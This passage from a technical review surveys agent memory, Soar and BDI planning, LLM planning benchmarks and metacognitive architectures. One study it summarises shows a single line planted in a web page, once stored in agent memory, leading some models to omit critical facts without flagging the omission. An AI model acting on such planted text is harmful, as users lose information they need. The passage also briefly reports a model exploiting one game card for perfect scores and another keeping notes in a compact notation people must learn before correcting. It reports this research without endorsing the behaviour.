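A better model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave systems a fixed set of possible answers, including a stale value as a lure. With a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, systems chose the stale value 61 to 66% of the time, whether they had the whole history in the context window or used one of three memory systems. Changing the model moved that rate by only one to three percentage points for the full history and for two of the memory systems, which suggests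 that the problem was how they stored and presented information. Some other systems rarely chose the stale value, but only because 60 to 94% of their answers were not in the set, so their low rate is not evidence of better memory.

For facts that people revise, such as addresses, settings and schedules, *When Does Memory Help?* provisionally recommends a memory that overwrites old facts rather than accumulating them. Summaries did well because the model rewrote them after every episode. But overwriting depends on extracting the right fact. An extractor that looked for fixed patterns missed facts outside its original subject area until the researchers added more patterns by hand. A general extractor that used a language model lost 60 points of accuracy in one part of the test and was more likely to take in stale records.

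### Following a change to its consequences

Replacing one fact may not be enough to keep the memory correct. Suppose a robot knows that the oven is broken. It has concluded that it should heat meals in the microwave, and therefore that it should order only microwave meals. When someone repairs the oven, the robot must reconsider both conclusions, although neither refers to a repair.

AI researchers were working on how to keep an agent's beliefs correct long before language models. A truth maintenance system records which premises support each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when its support fails. A related theory from 1985, by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, adds the principle of minimal change, under which an agent should give up no more of its beliefs than the new information requires. *PACMI* (2026) applies the approach to agent memories in ordinary language,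 with two changes. A language model has to work out how a new message affects an old memory, because no formal link between them exists. And memories are graded by validity rather than simply accepted or rejected, so a doubtful one ranks lower when the agent searches.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) shows most clearly how much the recorded links matter. Its system, StateGraph, stores dependencies between memories as a graph and passes each change along them. The researchers used F1, a score lowered by both missed items and false alarms, to measure how well it identified the affected memories. For memories three or more steps from the change, StateGraph scored 75.1, but only 17.9 when it did not pass changes along the graph. The score of a language model that read the full history without a graph fell from 64.2 at one step to 25.7 at three or more.

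Withdrawing too much is also an error. The robot should keep using the microwave after the repair if the user also prefers it. When the researchers removed StateGraph's check for such alternative support, its score fell by 11.3 points. StateGraph had much less of an advantage on public memory benchmarks, which mostly do not test chains of consequences. It scored 52.0% on STALE, against 51.7% for a rival, and 36.6% on another benchmark, against 43.1% for an older system. The researchers did not test any of these differences for statistical significance.

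### Preferences that change, and preferences that reach too far

People rarely say when a preference no longer holds. Someone who told an agent last year that they love spicy food may now say only that dinner kept them awake again. Benchmarks now cover parts of this problem. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) says that PersonaMem tests both whether a model remembers a preference from many turns earlier and whether it overrides that preference when the user changes their mind, while PrefEval includes both stated and implied preferences. The two abilities PersonaMem tests conflict, because an agent that drops old preferences at the slightest hint will do well at updating and badly at remembering.

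An implied change is also an inference, and it may be wrong. One bad night does not prove that somebody has stopped liking chillies. In such cases, the contested state in *MoM* works better than overwriting, because the agent can keep both interpretations and ask when the answer matters.

Even a correct and current preference can cause harm if the agent applies it where the user would not want it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this in 100 scenarios where the user needed certain facts to make a sound decision. The memory held either neutral information or a sign that the user liked short answers. The sign came from the user's description of their own character, a stated preference, a note the model had written itself, or a single line planted in a web page. All four sources led to answers that left out critical information, and most of these answers gave no hint that anything was missing.

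The size of the effect varied greatly between models. On the main measure in *Remembered as Brief*, Gemini scored 0.49, while Haiku and Luna scored 0.08 and 0.07. Gemini and DeepSeek acted on the planted line almost every time, while Luna and Haiku ignored it. This difference suggests that the fault is avoidable. The planted line's effect on Gemini and DeepSeek also shows why it matters who may edit an agent's memory. A developer could also store each preference with its scope, for example that the user wants short answers to routine questions but full warnings about food safety.

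### Learning from practice

An agent that learns on the job must keep its facts current and also work out for itself which lessons are worth recording. Epoch AI tests the second ability with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The part that the benchmark uses has up to 21 objectives to complete, and an experienced person needs two to four hours to play it once. According to *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent normally plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two games. The harness compacts the conversation several times in each game, so a lesson survives only if it is in a summary or in the agent's notes.

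The first results, published in July in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), were poor. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve even over 30 games, and all stayed far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. Much of the trouble came from fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and a random player lost 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and their losses did not fall as they played more games. They also tried few different decks, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

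To find out whether better notes would have helped, Epoch gave the agents a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice. They completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, a modest gain given that the guide was close to an answer key. This suggested that the agents had trouble using good notes as well as writing them. A later guide with more specific steps had a larger effect, so the first guide may have been part of the problem.

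Generality Labs, an outside auditor, reviewed the benchmark at the end of July and found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled those notes with irrelevant anecdotes. It proposed forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined, arguing that the test should partly measure whether agents tidy their notes on their own. Keeping more of the raw conversation instead did not help every model. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with compaction at 250,000 tokens than with compaction near the limit of the context window, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

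Since a stronger model may play better from the start, Epoch also calculates a learning score, which is the result of a full run minus the result of a run with only two games, in which the agent has to do its best at once. At the time of the audit, these scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI reported that month that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. Epoch has since banned the card, although Epoch's best human player had also relied on it.

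The newest results overturn the July headline. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Only 13 of Epoch's 15 human recruits finished. According to the benchmark's documentation, their learning score is the difference between their last two games and their first two. The score may overstate how much they learned, because they knew that the first games would not count.

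Other tests also point to fast progress. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which measures how agents improve during long runs in realistic environments, finds that the speed of learning has doubled roughly every three months across generations of leading models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept unusually precise notes, recording objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. Such notes help the agent's score, but a person must learn to read them before correcting them.

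None of this shows whether the memories stay correct over time. The rules of Earthborne Rangers don't change between games, so an agent has to discard lessons that were wrong from the start but never ones that have become outdated.

### What to write, merge, retire and forget

Whatever form the memory takes, its designer has to make four kinds of decision about its contents. Each can go wrong in two directions, and the two errors usually look different to someone observing the agent.

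| Decision | If the agent does too little | If the agent does too much |
|---|---|---|
| Write | It repeats a question or mistake that an earlier session settled | Searches return trivia, or an unchecked success that fails again when reused |
| Merge | Old and new values appear together, and answers vary between them | Answers blend two events, or lose a date or an exception |
| Retire | It fails at tasks that it can do with its memory switched off | It asks again about something that is still true |
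| Forget | Useful memories get lost among irrelevant ones | A rare but important fact is missing when needed |

Merging new information into stored facts too often can make an agent's memory worse, because each rewrite gives the model another chance to drop a detail. *AtomMem* (2026) compared two policies on the same facts, taken from LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. The first policy rewrote a stored fact whenever new information about the same item changed or extended it, which led to 959 rewrites. The second rewrote a fact only when new information logically contradicted it, which led to 301. The second policy gave better answers on every type of question, and the first did worse on most measures than the basic system with neither policy.

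Detecting late retirement of a stored procedure requires a comparison, because a single wrong answer does not show whether memory caused it. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) used small shopping tasks with almonds and rice crackers, and determined in advance which answer an agent would give if it followed an outdated instruction. Each task also had a version with no stored procedure. An error that appeared only with the memory counted as associated with it, though the researchers did not claim causation from one such contrast. A developer can run the same check on a finished agent by repeating a sample of failed tasks with the memory switched off.

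ACT-R offers a tempting shortcut for forgetting, which is to delete any memory whose activation falls below a threshold. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) objects that existing deletion rules depend on time and not on meaning. It proposes storing how each observation changed the agent's estimate of the world, and limiting how far a source can move that estimate. The paper also gives a reason for caution when choosing a memory system by its published score. When a lenient language-model judge and a strict word-matching measure scored the same answers to LoCoMo questions, their results differed by 27.5 points, far more than the gap between many rival systems.

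An agent that forgets memories based on their age or how often they are used would lose an egg allergy that somebody mentioned once, a year ago. One remedy is to score importance separately. *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) keeps a factual record of each event and a second record of its emotional meaning, with a number for its importance. To retrieve emotional records, the agent first finds the 30 most similar to the situation and then keeps the ten most important of those, which prevents intense but unrelated memories from crowding out relevant ones. In three scenarios about personal conflicts, this method retrieved an average of 9.3 of ten memories that the researchers had marked as critical, compared with 5.0 using similarity alone. Five people rated the resulting answers without knowing which system produced them. They gave this method the highest average rating,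 but the differences between pairs of systems were not statistically significant. A developer can handle an allergy more simply by having the harness keep a short list of safety facts, put it in every prompt that involves food, and never let the agent delete an entry because it is old.

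## Choosing actions, planning and keeping to a goal

An agent with accurate memories can still choose badly. It has to decide what to do next, look ahead when a wrong step would set it back, and stay with a goal long enough to reach it. A classic puzzle shows how Soar handles the first two. Suppose the kitchen robot needs exactly 4 litres of water and has two unmarked jugs, which hold 5 and 3 litres. It can fill a jug at the tap, empty one into the sink, or pour from one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full.

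### One decision in Soar

Soar begins the puzzle by going through the five steps of its decision cycle. The sensors report two empty jugs (input). One rule calculates the free space in each jug, and other rules use the result to propose filling any jug that isn't full (proposal). No rule proposes emptying or pouring, since there is no water yet. Soar picks one of the proposed operators, such as filling the large jug (selection). The rules for that operator write a command for the robot's arm (application), and Soar sends it (output).

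The Soar manual divides selection into eight steps. Soar first looks for an operator that a rule has marked as required. If there is none, it collects the acceptable candidates, removes any that a rule prohibits or rejects, and then any that are worse than another candidate. It then favours operators with a "best" preference and drops those with a "worst" preference. If several remain and the rules mark them as equally good, Soar picks one, by default at random. Because of this order, an operator that is better than a particular rival beats it even when the rival has a "best" preference. This is counterintuitive, but it lets a direct comparison outweigh a judgement about one operator alone.

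Some preferences are numbers that estimate future reward, and Soar can adjust them through reinforcement learning. According to Laird, these numbers affect the choice only when the other preferences don't settle it. A hand-written rule against collisions therefore applies from the start, whatever a robot has learned about moving quickly.

Soar can also withdraw an operator it has already selected, for example if somebody takes the large jug away. It then waits until the next selection step to choose another, so that all the relevant rules can respond to the change first.

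### When the rules do not settle the choice

At the start of the puzzle, the robot could fill either jug, and none of its rules prefers one. Soar then registers an impasse. The manual lists four types, one of which has two forms:

| Impasse | What causes it | What can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several operators are acceptable and the preferences do not choose between them | A preference that favours one, removes the others, or makes them all equal |
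| Conflict | One rule says A is better than B, another that B is better than A | A preference that requires one operator or removes the alternatives |
| Constraint failure | Rules require two operators at once, or both require and prohibit the same one | Withdrawing the preferences that clash; adding more does not help |
| No change in the state | No rule proposes an acceptable operator | A new proposal |
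| No change in the operator | Soar has selected an operator, but no rule carries it out, or it needs more time | Carrying it out in smaller steps, or waiting for it to finish |

For each impasse, Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace with a description of the problem and a link to the state where it arose. Soar runs the same decision cycle there. Rules in the substate can read everything in the states above it, but movement and perception still go through the top state. To resolve the impasse, Soar may search, consult long-term memory, ask a person or, in some combined designs, call a language model. If it reaches another impasse in the substate, it opens a further substate below.

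An impasse in Soar can be a normal part of carrying out a task. "Make an omelette" is a useful operator even though no single rule can carry it out. Selecting it leads to an impasse, and Soar uses the resulting substate to break the job into fetching, beating and frying eggs. Soar therefore needs no separate planning module, but somebody still has to write the rules that propose those smaller steps.

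### Solving the puzzle in a substate

*Part V* of the Soar tutorial, which covers planning and learning, solves a version of the puzzle that uses gallons. Getting 1 gallon into the smaller jug, the goal in that version, takes four actions. Getting 4 litres into the larger jug takes at least six, but the method is the same.

With the contents written as (large jug, small jug), the robot starts at (0, 0), where filling the large jug and filling the small one are tied. In the substate, Soar evaluates each candidate by trying it on a copy of the state. Filling the large jug changes the copy to (5, 0), while the real jugs stay empty. That is not the goal, so the search continues from the copy. Three operators are now possible, which leads to another tie and another substate.

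The search could easily keep returning to the same states. The tutorial prevents this with a rule that counts an operator as a failure if it leads back to a state already in the stack of substates. Suppose the search has reached (2, 0) by the route in the table below. Filling the large jug would lead back to (5, 0), filling the small one to (2, 3), and emptying the large one to (0, 0). Soar rejects all three, so only pouring remains.

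| Contents before | Operators proposed | Action on the shortest route | Contents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | Fill the large jug | (5, 0) |
| (5, 0) | 3 | Pour large into small | (2, 3) |
| (2, 3) | 4 | Empty the small jug | (2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 4 | Pour large into small | (0, 2) |
| (0, 2) | 4 | Fill the large jug | (5, 2) |
| (5, 2) | 4 | Pour large into small | (4, 3) |

At (5, 2), the small jug has room for one more litre, so pouring leaves 4 litres in the large one. Soar evaluates this as a success and converts the evaluation into a "best" preference for pouring, which resolves the deepest tie. Without learning, Soar soon loses that preference and has to find the rest of the route again as it moves back up the stack.

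This kind of search does not guarantee the shortest solution. If Soar evaluates the small jug first, it may choose an eight-action route that begins by filling that jug.

### What chunking keeps

Chunking saves the result of the search. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and collects the facts from outside the substate on which they depended. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. The last tie in the puzzle would give a rule roughly like this:

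*If the goal is 4 litres in the large jug, the large jug is full, the small jug has room for exactly 1 litre, and pouring large into small is a candidate, then pouring is the best choice.*

With similar rules for the other five choices, the robot can solve the puzzle again without any search. These rules are more flexible than a fixed list of steps. If somebody empties the small jug when the state is (0, 2), the state returns to (0, 0), and the rule for two empty jugs applies again.

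How widely a new rule applies depends on the details of the learning algorithm. Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning* describes an arithmetic agent that learned 1,263 rules in version 9.4, each tied to particular digits. In version 9.6 it learned eight, because the newer algorithm also records why a value matched and can often replace it with a variable. Chunking, Soar's mechanism for learning rules, is off by default. Laird writes that Soar does not use it for decisions based on numeric preferences, since the same substate might produce a different result next time.

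Chunking also preserves mistakes, as the tutorial shows with another puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. With two of each on the right bank, sending one missionary across alone fails, because it leaves one missionary with two cannibals. Soar learned to reject any crossing with one missionary, including the safe one in which a cannibal goes too. The original rule for moving people didn't test who else was in the boat, so the learned rule didn't either. Adding a condition to the original rule fixed the problem.

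Counting the people who had already crossed, as a rough measure of progress, made the first search much faster. But it made performance worse once chunking was on, because the measure was sometimes wrong and chunking turned its errors into rules. People can read and correct such rules, but any proof about the agent covers only the rules it had when the proof was made.

### Adopting an intention and keeping it

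Soar uses preferences to choose its next operator, while belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are designed around longer-lasting commitments. Their design follows a theory of human planning that the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are outcomes it would like, and intentions are the outcomes or plans it has committed to.

Suppose the robot would like to make an omelette and also to tidy the kitchen. It believes that there are eggs in the pantry, so both are possible. After comparing them, it adopts making the omelette as an intention. This intention leads it to plan how to get the eggs and to rule out incompatible options, such as using the last eggs for a cake. According to Fan and Lan, an intention persists until a condition for reconsidering it applies, which protects the agent from drifting off its goal and from endless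 replanning.

A designer has to state the conditions for dropping a goal. The usual ones are that the agent has achieved the goal, that it now believes the goal is impossible, or that the reason for the goal no longer applies, for example because the user has ordered a pizza. An instruction to stop should also count.

Reconsidering takes time, and the agent may switch between goals without finishing any of them. An agent that reconsiders too rarely will go on cooking after the pizza arrives. A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes c seconds, each step of the task takes s seconds, and the intention becomes pointless with a small probability p at each step. If the robot checks after every k steps, it will work on a pointless task for about k/2 steps before it finds out. The average loss per step is then about

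c/k + p × s × k/2

which is lowest when k = √(2c/(ps)). With a one-second check, five-second steps and one such change per 1,000 steps, the best interval is 20 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking time per step | Wasted work per step | Total loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s | under 0.01 s | 1.00 s |
| 20 | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 0.10 s |
| 200 | under 0.01 s | 0.50 s | about 0.50 s |

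If such changes happened 25 times as often, the best interval would fall to four steps. These numbers are invented. The model also gives all wasted work the same weight, so a robot that might damage something should check more often than the formula indicates.

An agent can reconsider what it is doing when relevant facts change, rather than on a timetable. For each substate, Soar records the facts in higher states that the substate's lasting conclusions depend on. If one of those facts changes, Soar discards the substate and starts again. This avoids needless checks, but Soar can't react to a change until it reaches working memory, and an opportunity unrelated to the recorded facts may not prompt it to reconsider.

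One combination that Fan and Lan did not find in modern language-model agents is persistent intentions together with conditions for reconsidering them and the ability to change method during a task. Some agents had parts of this combination. Fan and Lan leave it to experiments to test whether having all of it would improve the agents.

### Planning by generating text

A language-model agent usually plans by writing. It may write a list of steps before it starts, or choose one action at a time and read each result before choosing the next. In both cases, the goal and the plan are text in the prompt. The model can follow, revise or ignore the plan at every call, so nothing determines when the agent should reconsider unless the harness adds a rule.

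The model also has no fixed procedure that makes it compare every option or notice a repeated state. It may do both in its written reasoning, much as Soar does in a substate, but it may also skip them. Many published texts contain the solution to the water jug puzzle, so the model may not need to search for it, and a correct answer to such a famous puzzle is weak evidence of planning.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on both ways of planning, with a language model as the judge. All 12 did better at choosing the next few actions from the results so far than at writing a whole plan in advance. GPT-5 was correct on 77.4% of next-step tasks and 74.5% of whole-plan tasks, while the older GPT-4o scored 57.6% and 19.5%. Adding irrelevant tools lowered GPT-5's score by 22 points on whole plans but only about 7 on next steps. An agent that commits to a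 complete list of steps has more chances to include a wrong tool and no feedback to correct it.

The benchmark also included impossible tasks. When the researchers had removed a tool that the task needed, GPT-5 recognised the problem in 75% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16%. Soar would register an impasse if no rule proposed an operator, but if a useless operator were still available, Soar could select it and carry on without recognising the problem.

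### Losing the way in a large set of tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) tested longer tasks in a simulated retail business. It has 327 tasks and 1,665 tools, but an agent never sees the whole list of tools. The agent searches for tools by describing the information it has or wants, then uses the result of one call as the input to another. Every task needs at least five different tool calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns.

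Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the ten models, at 77.06%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 63.08% and GPT-5.4 scored 51.90%. Models that searched backward from the information they wanted, as well as forward from what they had, tended to do better.

The researchers then replaced some useful tools with faulty ones, always leaving at least one route to finish the task. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest. Tools that failed silently, such as one that gave a customer's refund status as "tuna", did more harm than tools that returned an error message.

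Even without the faulty tools, most failed runs began well. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, took a step that did not help, and never made progress again. In 78.0% of cases across the failed runs Liu and colleagues analysed, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped before it made an unhelpful call, so a lack of options was usually not the cause. The agent tended to use the tool it had found most recently. Telling agents to keep going after a wrong answer, up to five times, raised the accuracy of most models by less than five points.

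This looks like a failure to reconsider at the right moment. A harness could count the calls that produce nothing new and, after three such calls, show the model every useful-looking tool it has found so far. PlanBench-XL tested neither this control nor a cognitive architecture, so it does not show that either would do better.

The researchers limited each model's output to 8,192 tokens, which may have lowered some scores by cutting off long reasoning. The models tested are also several releases behind those of late 2026. Given the newer models' results in Slay the Spire and on long proofs, current agents would probably score higher on PlanBench-XL, but it is harder to guess how much better they would recover from silent failures.

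### Is planning one ability or two?

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) argue that a single planning score hides two abilities. They tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions from ACPBench-Hard, which divides planning into eight kinds of task.

The first ability, called operational reasoning, is working out whether an action is possible and what it will change, such as what happens in the jug puzzle when the robot pours from (5, 2). The second, structural enumeration, concerns the whole set of possible states. For example, the jugs can never hold 4 litres and 1 litre at the same time, because every action leaves at least one jug full or empty. The robot can also know, without having found a solution, that the small jug must be full at some point in every solution.

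Huang and colleagues compared several statistical models of the answers. The one they preferred multiplies two probabilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are a question's difficulty on each, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If the two factors are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 0.18. Perfecting the first ability raises that chance only to 0.20.

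Larger models and step-by-step reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. The researchers also used a harness that told the model to keep files of states to explore, states it had visited, dead ends and candidate answers. The harness closely imitates a search program, but it did no better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning for seven of the eight models it worked with. By contrast, a short conventional program can list all 16 states that the two jugs can reach and answer both questions above with certainty.

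The evidence for exactly two abilities is moderate. The preferred model correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers held back for testing, against 84.7% for a model with one ability. The study provides little evidence about the largest commercial models, which may be much better at the second ability.

### Familiar words make planning easier

Renaming the jugs "zib" and "wug" would not change how to solve the jug puzzle, but it might make the puzzle harder for a language model. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested this in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, using 40 problems about stacking blocks. They replaced the names of actions and facts with meaningless tokens and left everything else unchanged, including the shortest solutions. Qwen 2.5-72B produced valid plans for 67.5% of the original problems, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced.

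The model always attempted a plan, and the extra failures came from badly formed or impossible actions. A conventional planner would not have this problem, because it uses names only as labels. Debnath and colleagues also found that an old planning heuristic, based on the assumption that no action undoes anything, predicted the length of the shortest solution well, with an average rank correlation of 0.931 across three sets of problems. A problem's inherent difficulty can therefore be quite separate from the difficulty its wording creates for a language model.

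The result comes from one older model and a small sample, so the size of the drop may not apply to newer models. A developer whose company has its own codes and abbreviations can still use the method to check whether an agent depends on the wording, by running the same tasks with plain names and with internal names.

### Checking plans before acting on them

Ordinary software can easily detect impossible actions. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built on this in 2024 with LLM-Modulo, which Debnath and colleagues describe as wrapping language model calls with formal verifiers. The language model proposes a plan, and external checkers accept or reject it. If they reject it, they can return the reason, and the model tries again until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

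For the jugs, the checker could be a program of a few dozen lines. It starts at (0, 0), applies each action in turn, and tests whether the large jug holds 4 litres at the end. If the third action pours into a jug that is already full, the checker reports that step, and the model can revise the plan from there. The robot carries out a plan only after it has passed the check.

Repeated attempts can help a lot. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of producing a valid plan, the chance of getting at least one in five attempts would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so the gain will usually be smaller. The checker cannot help if the model never proposes a valid plan, whereas an exhaustive search of the 16 jug states would be certain to find one.

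A checker is also only as good as its model of the task. If the small jug leaks and the model omits the leak, the checker will accept a plan that leaves the wrong amount of water. It will also accept a plan that empties the jug onto the floor, unless somebody has specified where the water should go. Soar's search in a substate has the same weakness, because it relies on rules that predict what each action will do.

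Tasks in an office or a shop are much harder to describe than the two-jug problem. A checker with a list of valid refund statuses would reject "tuna". But if the faulty tool returned "approved" for a refund the shop had refused, the checker would need the shop's own records to detect the error.

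## Making an agent check its own knowledge and progress

A plan checker works only where somebody has described the task well enough for a program to use the description. For other tasks, an agent depends on self-monitoring, which psychologists call metacognition. Much of the AI research on metacognition starts from an account that Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published in 1990.

In one model of metacognition, the mind has two levels. The object level does the task, such as recalling a name or solving an equation. The meta level uses information from the object level to track how it is doing (monitoring) and changes what it does (control). Someone trying to recall a name may feel that they know it before it comes to mind. That feeling results from monitoring, and searching longer because of it is control.

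*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, stresses that monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Suppose a user tells the kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A robot that logs the instruction as ambiguous and then picks up the metal bowl anyway has monitoring without control. A robot that asks for permission before every action has control without monitoring, because it treats its good and bad decisions alike. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) counts monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available for later evaluation or control. A developer can apply this criterion to any confidence score or progress report in an agent by asking which action it can change.

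Soar's impasse passes that test, since it opens a substate, but it occurs only when the rules fail to settle a choice.

### MIDCA's second cycle

The Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture (MIDCA) implements the two levels as two loops. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version with a complete second loop. The first loop perceives the world, interprets it, checks which goals the agent has achieved, commits to a goal, plans and acts. After each of these phases, MIDCA runs the whole second loop before continuing the first.

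The second loop reads a trace, a record of the first loop's steps and of the agent's mental state before and after each one. A mental state has seven entries: the current goal, the list of pending goals, the plan, the model of the world, any discrepancies the agent has detected, any explanations it has found, and its last action. The second loop compares the trace with expectations about how thinking should go, such as that there should be a goal in memory before planning and a plan afterwards. If there is no plan, the agent's reasoning has failed, even if no problem has appeared in the world yet.

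Cox and colleagues use a gardening agent that has to kill invasive plants with herbicide and preserve native ones. Its model of spraying omits the fact that herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. MIDCA corrects the model as follows:

1. The agent sprays an invasive plant, and a native plant next to it dies. The first loop detects the discrepancy but cannot explain it.
2. The second loop finds in the trace that an explanation step began with a discrepancy and ended without an explanation, which violates an expectation.
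3. It searches a library of stored explanation patterns and finds one that fits: the agent had just sprayed, no other agent was nearby, and so its knowledge of spraying must be incomplete.
4. It adopts the goal of learning a better model of spraying, and a planner works out how to reach that goal. Here the plan has one step, which is to run a learning program.
5. The program derives a rule from examples, such as that spraying a square also affects the square to its north. MIDCA adds this effect to its model, and the first loop resumes.

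The second loop can also respond to a failure by changing the agent's goal or its method of reasoning. According to *Anticipatory Thinking* (2019), earlier work on MIDCA had produced a meta level that could switch planning algorithms during a run.

Cox and colleagues tested the gardening agent in two experiments of 2,000 random problems each, with one to 20 goals per problem. It achieved more of its goals than a standard planning agent in both. The advantage was larger when 75% of the plants were native than when 60% were, because the smaller share gave the agent fewer cases of native plants next to invasive ones. However, the standard agent could not learn at all, so the experiments show that learning how herbicide spreads helps, but not that an agent needs a second loop to learn it. Cox and colleagues see a problem with adding a comparison to an agent that learns without metacognition,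 because they regard deliberate learning as metacognitive in itself. A developer deciding whether to build a second loop would still want that comparison. The diagnosis also works only if the library already has a pattern that fits the failure.

Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 36 architectures that keep a record of their own processing in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*. They saw promise for adaptability, explanation and overall performance, but found no shared benchmarks for comparing the systems. Many designers had taken ideas directly from human psychology and reinvented parts that earlier systems already had.

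### Self-monitoring without a separate loop

The Common Model of Cognition has no module for self-monitoring, and three of its originators would like to keep it that way. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, argue that thinking about one's own thinking can use the same decision cycle as thinking about eggs. It differs only in its subject. The agent therefore needs information about its own processing in working memory, and the proposal makes three additions to supply it:

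- a status report from each module, for example that a retrieval failed, that a result is uncertain, or that an answer seems to exist but has not come to mind;
- an episodic memory, from which the agent can reconstruct how it reached an earlier decision;
- a way to represent imagined situations, past or future, that the agent will not confuse with the present one.

Soar already has versions of all three. ACT-R has status reports for some modules, but only some functions of an episodic memory. Its developers have to keep imagined situations apart by convention.

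One example in the proposal is a one-armed robot that has to put leftovers in the refrigerator. For each item, it opens the door, fetches the item, puts it inside and closes the door. Afterwards its instructor tells it to improve. The robot recalls the episode and finds that it kept returning to the same situation, because it closed the door and then immediately opened it again. It imagines having just stored one item while others are still on the counter, suppresses closing the door, and learns a rule to do the same in future. Because every action had succeeded, the status reports would probably not have led to this improvement without a person telling the robot that something was wrong.

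The two designs give the agent different access to its own workings. MIDCA's second loop works from a full trace and can rewrite the agent's model of an action. In the design of Laird and colleagues, the agent cannot inspect the rules in its long-term memory and can reason only about what reaches working memory. They accept this restriction because it keeps processing efficient and agrees with neural models of memory. In return, the agent can use all its existing abilities, including learning, to monitor itself without extra modules. The proposal includes worked examples but no experiment.

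### Deciding when to ask for help

A language-model planner has no built-in impasse. If it has to choose between two bowls, it will usually name one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo that makes the robot ask a person when the model's scores do not clearly favour one action. It has four steps:

1. The model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
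2. The software presents the five choices to the model as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter. It does not use the probability of a whole written action, because that depends heavily on the number of words.
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

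Suppose the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35, two other actions 0.06 and 0.04, and the fifth close to zero. With a threshold of 0.10, only the two bowls remain, so the robot asks which one the user means. A robot that always took the most likely option would have chosen the plastic bowl without asking. If the plastic bowl had scored 0.93 and nothing else had reached 0.10, KnowNo would have let the robot act without asking.

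The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the scores of any model into a list of options with a known chance of containing the right one. A developer first collects N example scenarios, marks the correct option in each, and records the score the model gave it. The developer also chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε. The software sorts the recorded scores from highest to lowest, and the threshold is the score in position

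k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, k is 341. A threshold of 0.10 would mean that the correct option scored at least 0.10 in 341 of the 400 examples.

The formula works because, if a new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the top 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. So the correct option stays on the list at least 85% of the time, and a person who sees the list can pick it. A developer who wants 95% has to use the score at position 381, which is lower. If that brought the threshold down to 0.05, the robot in the example would have three options to ask about.

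Ren and colleagues make this usable with two refinements. The 85% is an average over the sets of examples a developer might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a lower rate, so they make the calibration slightly stricter to ensure that the promised rate holds for 99% of possible sets. For tasks with several steps, they record the lowest score that the correct option received at any step, so that the same argument applies to whole tasks rather than single steps.

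### What the guarantee covers

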